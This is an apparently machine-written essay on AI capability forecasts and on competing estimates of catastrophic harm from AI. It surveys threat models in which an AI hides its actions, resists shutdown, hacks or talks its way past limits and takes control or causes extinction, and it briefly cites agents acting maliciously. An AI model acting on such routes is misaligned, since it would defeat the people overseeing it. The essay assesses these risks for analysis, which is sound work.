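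The 2026 forecast was far too low by the rules of the question. The score is weaker evidence about AI's ability, because it reflects only five problems solved by GPT-5.2 out of 15. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more of 15 about one time in twenty, and the chance that some model scores that high by luck rises with every model that takes the test. A reader commented on the survey that earlier models had solved three of the problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two.

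In spring 2026 the panel forecast AI models' *time horizon*. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, times skilled people on software tasks and uses those times to estimate the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. The best horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

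The experts in effect predicted an immediate slowdown in the growth of the horizon. Their forecast implied that it would double about every seven months, while METR's results since late 2024 implied a doubling every 4.2 months. At that faster rate, the horizon would have grown from 1.5 to about 6 hours by the end of the year.

Something similar may have happened with forecasting itself. ForecastBench compares AI forecasts with those that superforecasters made in 2024. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat these forecasts by 2028, while the median expert expected it to do so by 2030. A simple trend line in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* put parity in late 2026. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with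 superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably matched the superforecasters, but found no clear sign that it had surpassed them.

The parity claim is disputed. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) points out that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price on questions taken from prediction markets. None of the 527 forecasters tested had shown that they could improve on that price, so a model might score well by copying it. The superforecasters' median had not clearly beaten the price either, so this is a stronger objection to the test than to the comparison between models and superforecasters.

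### A group that came closer

Forecasters who expected rapid AI progress made more accurate predictions for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the forecasts of 421 survey respondents, whom the organisers recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media. Half of the respondents thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

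| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
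| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Some participants also gave 80% ranges, which contained the outcome about 77% of the time on average across the seven questions. They were far better calibrated than the company executives were in their stock-market forecasts. But the 77% figure is based on seven outcomes from a single year, several of which depended on the same AI models.

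The survey's timing also helped the participants somewhat. While it was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards.

The survey's participants did worst on the figures that were not test scores. Their revenue forecasts had an error ratio of 1.9, and only 58% of their ranges for revenue contained the outcome. One reason is that the survey gave an outdated starting figure. But even from the true figure of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, the threefold growth that the more optimistic participants expected would have produced only $19 billion. Their forecasts of public concern had an error ratio of about 0.3. People who expect AI to advance quickly can therefore underestimate its commercial success and overestimate how much the public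 will worry about it.

### How fast AI is learning to hack

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates time horizons for hacking tasks. Late in 2025, the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. By February 2026, AISI had revised this estimate to 4.7 months. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

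Doubling every eight months produces eightfold growth in two years, compared with about 34-fold for doubling every 4.7 months. Someone who used the first figure to plan defences for late 2027 would have had to raise the estimate more than fourfold within three months, and that revision would not yet have included the newest models.

AISI did not offer either trend as a forecast. It tested how much the second trend depended on any single model by leaving out one at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The test showed that the estimate fitted the existing data well, but not whether the next models would continue the trend.

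Other researchers also found faster growth. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, estimated that AI's offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus based its method on METR's, so the two methods could share some weaknesses.

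AISI also builds *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks that a model has to break into. In spring 2026 Claude Mythos Preview completed one range in six of ten attempts and another, previously unsolved, in three of ten. AISI then built harder ranges, the hardest of which, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted weakness. On 1 December 2026 AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved it in every completed run, whereas OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what an ordinary user could do with them.

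### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research during 2027. Early in 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025 and judged that measurable progress had been very roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes about eighteen months. Some of the writers already expected events to come later than the scenario when it was published, so not all of the gap should count as error in their best estimates. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved their expected dates slightly earlier, so not every revision has been toward later dates.

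Forecasters on Metaculus have also pushed back their median date for "weakly general AI". In 2023 it was about 2026, but by July 2026 it was August 2028. The question requires a single system to pass several tests, including a Turing test and an old video game, so the date depends partly on whether anyone builds and tests such a system. The forecast can't be scored until the question resolves, but if the newer date is right, people who planned around the 2023 forecast expected the event too soon.

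Promises about self-driving cars failed more clearly. In 2016 Ford said it would have a fully autonomous car, with no steering wheel, in large-scale ride services by 2021. It never did, and closed its self-driving venture in 2022. In April 2019 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, predicted that more than a million robotaxis would be on the road in 2020, but Tesla had none that year. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, opened a fully driverless service to the public in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area.

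Both companies had a commercial reason to sound confident. Their cars also had to handle rare situations almost perfectly, a difficulty that demonstrations hide. If a car drives 1,000 miles without a serious fault, its developer can be 95% confident only that the fault rate is below about one in 330 miles. American drivers cause roughly one death per 80 million miles. To show with the same confidence that a car is at least that safe, a company would need about 240 million miles without a death. A car could therefore look nearly finished years before anyone could safely remove the driver.

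The slow arrival of self-driving cars is a good reason for caution about forecasts of AI in jobs that demand high reliability, since a taxi that fails one time in ten is useless. It is a weak reason to dismiss forecasts of AI-assisted attacks, because a hacker can fail nine times and still do damage on the tenth attempt.

### When a test runs out of hard tasks

METR calculates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its success rate on tasks of different lengths. The curve falls as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the task length at which it crosses 50% (or 80%). METR can place this point accurately only if the test includes some tasks that the model usually solves and others that it usually fails.

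Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In May, METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because few of its tasks were that long (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

AISI has the same difficulty. Only six of its cyber tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time. If those six are a random sample of long tasks, a model that solves only 61% of such tasks would have a 5% chance of solving all six. The perfect score therefore does not establish that the model meets AISI's 80% standard on other tasks of that length.

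The result also depends on the software around a model and on how much text the model may read and write. AISI uses simple software and limits the text to 2.5 million *tokens* (word fragments) per task. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The limit makes models comparable but understates what they can do. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges and finds that even more would probably help. A higher token limit raised one model's horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours in Lyptus's study, equivalent to about ten months of progress at the trend Lyptus estimates.

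A benchmark score is therefore closer to a lower bound on a model's ability than an upper bound. Failure would be evidence of an upper bound only if testers had tried hard to make the model succeed, using better software and larger budgets. Even then, the bound would apply to that model and not to the next, as GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy showed.

The same proportional increase in time horizon may also be harder to achieve at some points on METR's scale than at others. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

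Judging by Lee's figures, AI progress sped up rather than slowing once the easier tasks were done. The horizon rose from 4 minutes to 40 in the 21 months between GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1, doubling about every six months. It then rose to 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in the next 14 months, doubling about every three and a half. Even if the true figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 hours, the bottom of METR's range, the later doublings took less than five months each.

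In November 2026 METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Models did worse when the work required judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

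### From a benchmark score to real work

METR has listed several ways in which its older tasks differ from most jobs. A computer can score the answers, the model does not have to work with other agents, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. That conclusion is too strong if ability at real work grows at the same rate from a lower starting point, because it would then reach the levels shown on the benchmark after a delay.

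Naam also disputes the rate in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He uses data that OpenAI and Google published about AI at work inside their companies. By his calculation, AI succeeded 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's scale were 33 and 41 times as long, and the forecast in the *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high.

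If the gap stayed at a factor of 33 and horizons doubled every four months, real work would lag behind the benchmark by about 20 months. Naam finds that the gap is widening, which would make the delay longer. Part of the gap comes from how METR measures time, since an expert familiar with the subject may finish a task up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. The high estimates come from extending a general index of AI ability beyond the task lengths METR could measure reliably. Employees may also give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would keep its success rate down.

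METR has tried to measure useful work more directly by comparing costs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that people spend about $2,500 worth of labour on each 1% improvement. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve an entry that volunteers had already refined many times. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while two older models achieved none. These gains are small, but larger ones were hard to find because the volunteers had already made the easier improvements.

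Outsiders find it even harder to judge how AI affects AI research inside companies. In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic's internal index of AI ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and judged that help from AI probably caused most of the acceleration by October 2026. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs explain much of it. According to Naam, Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from the published report, so other researchers cannot check which explanation is right.

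## How much harm advanced AI could do: the competing estimates

Published estimates of how much damage AI could do range from harms like those that came with electricity and the internet to the death of every human being. People disagree partly because they are answering different questions. Faster progress in hacking or mathematics does not by itself show how much damage is possible.

The estimates do not all define catastrophe the same way. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) distinguishes extinction from the wider category of *existential risks*, which also includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers. A *global catastrophe* does serious damage worldwide but may leave many survivors. Benjamin Boudreaux of the RAND Corporation, quoted in The Debrief, also includes a future in which people survive but no longer do anything meaningful.

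Nearly everyone in the debate is talking about future systems. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown.

### RAND's three routes to extinction

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) tested the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to refute the hypothesis by examining nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate.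 They considered only whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try.

The RAND team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. There are too few warheads to hit everyone or irradiate all farmland. Burning the places with the most fuel would still produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. That comparison does not depend on disputed estimates of how much soot a particular war would make, but it does not quite prove that people would survive. This finding also applies only to existing arsenals. Edward Geist, another RAND researcher, told a panel that a country could probably build an arsenal capable of causing extinction "if it really wanted to", according to The Debrief.

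Diseases were harder to rule out. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A disease that infected all 8.2 billion people would have to kill about 99.99994% of them to leave only 5,000. Vermeer's team thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality, but an AI would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's conclusion that "we cannot rule out the possibility".

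The team decided that warming from extra carbon dioxide would not be enough to cause human extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make far more powerful greenhouse gases that last for centuries or longer. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, would leave people nowhere to live. The team called this "a true extinction threat" but was unsure how AI would help bring it about.

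A rough check suggests that 300 million tonnes of sulphur hexafluoride may be too low an amount. The gas is one of the strongest greenhouse gases. Mixed through the atmosphere, that much of it would trap about 6.5 watts per square metre, or 1.7 times as much as a doubling of carbon dioxide. At the usual estimate of 3 °C per doubling, the world would warm by about 5 °C. That would be a disaster, but the poles would remain habitable unless the warming set off much larger changes. Making more of the gas is physically possible, but a larger amount would be harder to hide.

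The study concluded that any of the three routes would require an AI to aim at extinction, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep running after its human maintainers were gone. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build such an AI, perhaps by accident, but he opposes halting AI development because people care a great deal about its benefits.

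### Could an AI take control first?

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that the study gives no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. The study does discuss combining them, noting that a pathogen would not need to be more than 99% lethal if nuclear weapons hit the remaining population centres. But a list of known methods can put an upper bound on the harm only if it is complete, and nobody can list everything that a more capable mind might try.

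The Observatory also objects that an AI could take power without killing many people, then cause extinction by any means and at any speed. It points out that the Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the population. Britain did not surrender, although bombs and missiles killed roughly 0.13% of its population during the war, about ten times the Dutch share. The Dutch also had a German army on their soil. The death toll that makes a country surrender varies, so the Dutch example shows only that conquest can be much easier than extermination.

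One reader defended RAND by pointing out that it had deliberately asked only about ways of killing everyone. That is fair, but the study therefore cannot establish how likely people are to lose control.

The study's assumptions about robots may also soon be out of date. It assumes that an AI would need either human helpers or capable robots to spread a disease. The Observatory replies that an AI could hire people, and a separate RAND paper raises the possibility that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI.

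### Slow adoption and outside limits

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will have profound effects, but over decades. They reason that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so better models do not immediately change the world.

They argue that AI is deployed slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on statistical methods that were decades old. A tool that seemed accurate at predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Use has been limited elsewhere too. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most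 3.5% of working hours. Factories needed nearly 40 years after the first central power station to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work.

They also argue that people can keep control of advanced AI. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their 2025 restatement, says this does not require *alignment*, meaning AI whose goals match people's. Many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, in its access to money, machines and legal authority, so the AI could not remove them by improving its own design. When something goes wrong, institutions can adapt. For example, after automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden stock-market crash in 2010, regulators introduced new automatic halts to trading.

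The evidence on adoption is good, but it mostly concerns careful users. A hospital may wait ten years to install a new system, but a criminal can use it the day it appears. The argument that harm will be limited therefore depends much more on control and defence than on slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their economic and safety arguments are largely independent of each other.

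They also describe what they consider the median outcome, without giving probabilities. Half of the possible outcomes could be worse than the median, so it is not an upper bound. They do not claim to know what will happen after AI becomes far more advanced than it is today, and if they are wrong, they expect to be wrong "wholesale" rather than slightly. Someone planning for the worst case would have to consider that possibility separately, much as the designers of Operation Castle should have separated the chance of a fizzle from the yield of a working bomb.

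One of their predictions that can be checked is that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. Another is that it would not do so at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI has since probably matched superforecasters on one disputed benchmark, which weakens the forecasting claim but does not refute it. They also cite forecasts made in 2021 by Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*. His predictions about the technology were remarkably accurate, but those about its social effects mostly got the direction of change wrong. In the weapons record, too, people often judged a device more accurately than its consequences.

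### Means that nobody has thought of

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superhuman AI would kill everyone. They hold that developers cannot reliably choose the goals of the systems they train, and that an AI with other goals would have reasons to take the resources people need to live. They say people would lose the resulting conflict, though nobody can say in advance how, just as a chess beginner can safely predict that the best program will win without being able to predict its moves.

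If this is right, RAND's list of methods cannot reassure anyone, because the AI would use one that isn't on it. But a chess program starts with as many pieces as its opponent. With only a king and a pawn against a full set, even the best program would lose to a competent amateur. An AI's starting position would likewise depend on its access to laboratories, factories, money and people. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can limit that access, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superhuman AI to talk, trick or hack its way past the limits.

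Their conclusion also requires all the premises to hold. If the premises about goals, motives and ability each had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before, there would be about a 73% chance that everyone dies, which is terrible but not certain. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, notes that as early as April 2022 Yudkowsky announced a strategy of "death with dignity" for his institute, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke.

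Behrens, Alfour and Miotti describe a related view that the first country or company to build sufficiently advanced AI could neutralise its opponents' defences using few resources. People would then remain in charge, but only some of them. The United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs for four years without gaining such supremacy over the Soviet Union. But it had few bombs at first, and the bombs could not design better bombs, whereas advanced AI might be able to design better AI.

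### The tournament's long-run estimates

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated the probability of these dangers. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The Forecasting Research Institute reported these median estimates.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
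|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.07% | 0.55% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. They evidently believed that a disaster caused by AI would be harder to survive. The experts thought AI was more likely than nuclear weapons to cause either outcome, and their estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was eight times the superforecasters'.

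In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side changed the other's views much, although participants had four months to discuss their reasons and an incentive to share their best arguments. Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, since nobody would be able to check the forecasts for decades. The participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts over the long range but not the short range. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

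This explanation is plausible, but neither the failure to converge nor the tournament's short-range results show which side was wrong. Axios reports the complaint that people who offer such odds are "just giving you their gut feeling". A gut feeling can be informative if the person has often been tested on similar questions, but no one has been tested on human extinction.

### Which limit is each side talking about?

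The table sets out which limit each position concerns and one premise on which past weapons forecasts provide some evidence.

| Position | Limit | Premise | What weapons forecasts add |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Mostly engineering; physical for greenhouse gases | The known routes are the ones that matter | Weaken it: physicists who listed ways to release atomic energy before 1938 missed fission |
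| Narayanan and Kapoor | Realised harm | People and institutions adapt in time | Support it in part: shelters saved lives and most states never built the bomb |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Engineering, then realised harm | There are powerful means that experts have not imagined | Support it in part: such means have existed, but most imagined ones failed |
| Tournament participants | Realised harm by 2100 | Judgement about rare disasters is reliable | Weaken it: experts often overstated the risk of attacks and new nuclear states |

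RAND's position is compatible with that of Narayanan and Kapoor, because an AI could be physically capable of killing everyone while people kept it away from the means to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control advanced AI without first aligning it, which directly contradicts Yudkowsky and Soares. Past weapons forecasts provide almost no evidence on that question, because the weapons had no goals of their own.

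### The atom and the bomber

People who warn about AI often point out that experts were wrong about the atom. In *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from Fermi's dismissal of a chain reaction that even a leading expert's first intuitions are a poor guide to drastic change. They add that people can always find plausible-sounding arguments against true claims. They do not claim that every remote possibility deserves worry.

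This modest version is right that a confident "no" is weak evidence when it rests only on the mechanisms known at the time. But it does not follow that experts who doubt an AI catastrophe are probably mistaken. If experts dismissed twenty alarming claims about new technologies and one proved true, for example, someone who knew only that experts had dismissed the next claim should give it about a 5% chance. That is easily enough to justify investigating a claim about human extinction, but not enough to believe it.

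The analogy between nuclear weapons and AI is also incomplete. Once physicists knew about fission, they could count neutrons to find out within months whether a chain reaction was plausible. Nobody has identified a comparable measurement that would show whether a superhuman AI would turn against people.

Sceptics can reply that experts overestimated the bomber. The British forecast of 1937 was ten times too high, and it left out people's ability to adapt. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that harm depends on more than the power of the technology. But the bombing of Hamburg and Tokyo later showed that the forecast had not exaggerated what bombers could do. Londoners also had time to learn between raids. Companies may similarly be able to learn from repeated AI-assisted hacking, but after an irreversible loss of control over AI, people could not use what they had learned to try again.

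The two analogies concern different limits, so they do not cancel out. Experts on the atom underestimated what engineers could build, while the air-raid planners overestimated the harm that bombing would cause. A forecaster could make both mistakes about AI at once by expecting too little of the technology and too much damage from it. Both arguments show only that a forecast may be wrong, which is true of almost any forecast, and they provide no way to estimate how large the error will be.

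### Are weapons a fair comparison?

One reason to doubt the comparison is that AI is a general-purpose technology. The Air Staff could at least multiply tons of bombs by casualties per ton, but no such unit exists for a technology that writes software, advises patients and might help design a virus. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare AI with electricity and the internet. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects at first would not mean that AI will keep resembling past technologies. Explosives, for example, improved slowly for centuries, and then the Hiroshima bomb released more than a thousand times the energy of the largest conventional bomb of the war.

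A defender of the comparison can answer that it is more about forecasters than devices. People give ranges that are too narrow for both stock prices and bomb yields, and there is no obvious reason they would do better when they predict harm from AI. Some of the worst harms from AI would also come through existing kinds of weapons. The history of biological attacks, for example, applies directly because an attacker with AI still needs materials and laboratory skill.

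Unlike a bomb, AI might also act on its own and look for ways round defences. Axios notes recent cases in which AI agents acted autonomously and maliciously. Weapons forecasts also involve intelligent opponents, such as the Soviet Union, which matched American multiple-warhead missiles. But those opponents were human and no cleverer than the people they faced. No weapons forecast has been tested against an opponent that could outthink all the defenders, so the objection stands on this point.

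A third objection is that AI has no settled theory of its limits. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, write that using the past to argue against AI risk "stands on shaky ground". If so, arguments for AI risk that rely on the past are equally shaky. The lack of a theory makes atmospheric ignition a poor comparison. But people also had no settled theory when they had to forecast which states would build nuclear weapons or whether terrorists would spread a disease. Those cases are closer to AI, and most of the forecasting errors in them were overestimates.

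That pattern is weaker evidence about extinction than it looks. If a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to study the record, so the absence of such a case can't show how rare these technologies are. The record can still show how forecasters misjudge disasters that leave survivors.

### Allowing for a mistaken argument

Some forecasts give advanced AI a low probability because they multiply the probabilities of many uncertain steps. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimate a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI will do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labor. They multiply ten conditional probabilities, which range from 16% for a sufficient fall in computing costs to 95% for avoiding a severe depression. Their estimate is about when such AI will arrive, not how much harm it could do.

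They acknowledge that a framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds". Ten steps at 58% each give about 0.4%, but ten at 80% give 11% and ten at 90% give 35%. They also note that such a calculation can mislead if it overlooks other paths to the same result or uses probabilities that do not take the earlier steps into account. They believe they avoided both errors.

The judges of the contest that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered gave figures from about 10% to 45%. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed a 10% chance that their framework was wrong, and in that case accepted the judges' lowest figure, their estimate would rise from 0.4% to about 1.4%, above the limit of 1% in their paper's title.

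The same correction matters more when a developer claims that a catastrophe is very unlikely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company calculates a 0.01% chance that its new AI system will cause one. An official thinks there is a 20% chance that the company's argument is unsound, and would put the risk at 5% if it is. The formula for arguments that may be wrong then gives a total risk of 80% of 0.01% plus 20% of 5%, or about 1%, which is about a hundred times the company's figure.

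| Change to one input | Total risk |
|---|---|
| No change | 1.0% |
| Calculated risk 0.001% instead of 0.01% | 1.0% |
| Calculated risk 0.1% instead of 0.01% | 1.1% |
| Chance of an unsound argument 2% instead of 20% | 0.11% |
| Risk if unsound 0.5% instead of 5% | 0.11% |
| Risk if unsound 50% instead of 5% | 10% |

As in Ord and colleagues' example, the calculated figure hardly affects the total. In practice, the total depends mostly on the risk if the argument is unsound, because people disagree about that risk far more than about the chance of a mistake. An official who used the superforecasters' median of 0.38% would get a total of 0.08%, and one who used the experts' 3% would get 0.6%. Someone who agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares and put the risk at 95% would get 19%. The highest total is more than 200 times the lowest, although all three people accept the company's calculation and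 agree on how likely it is to be unsound.
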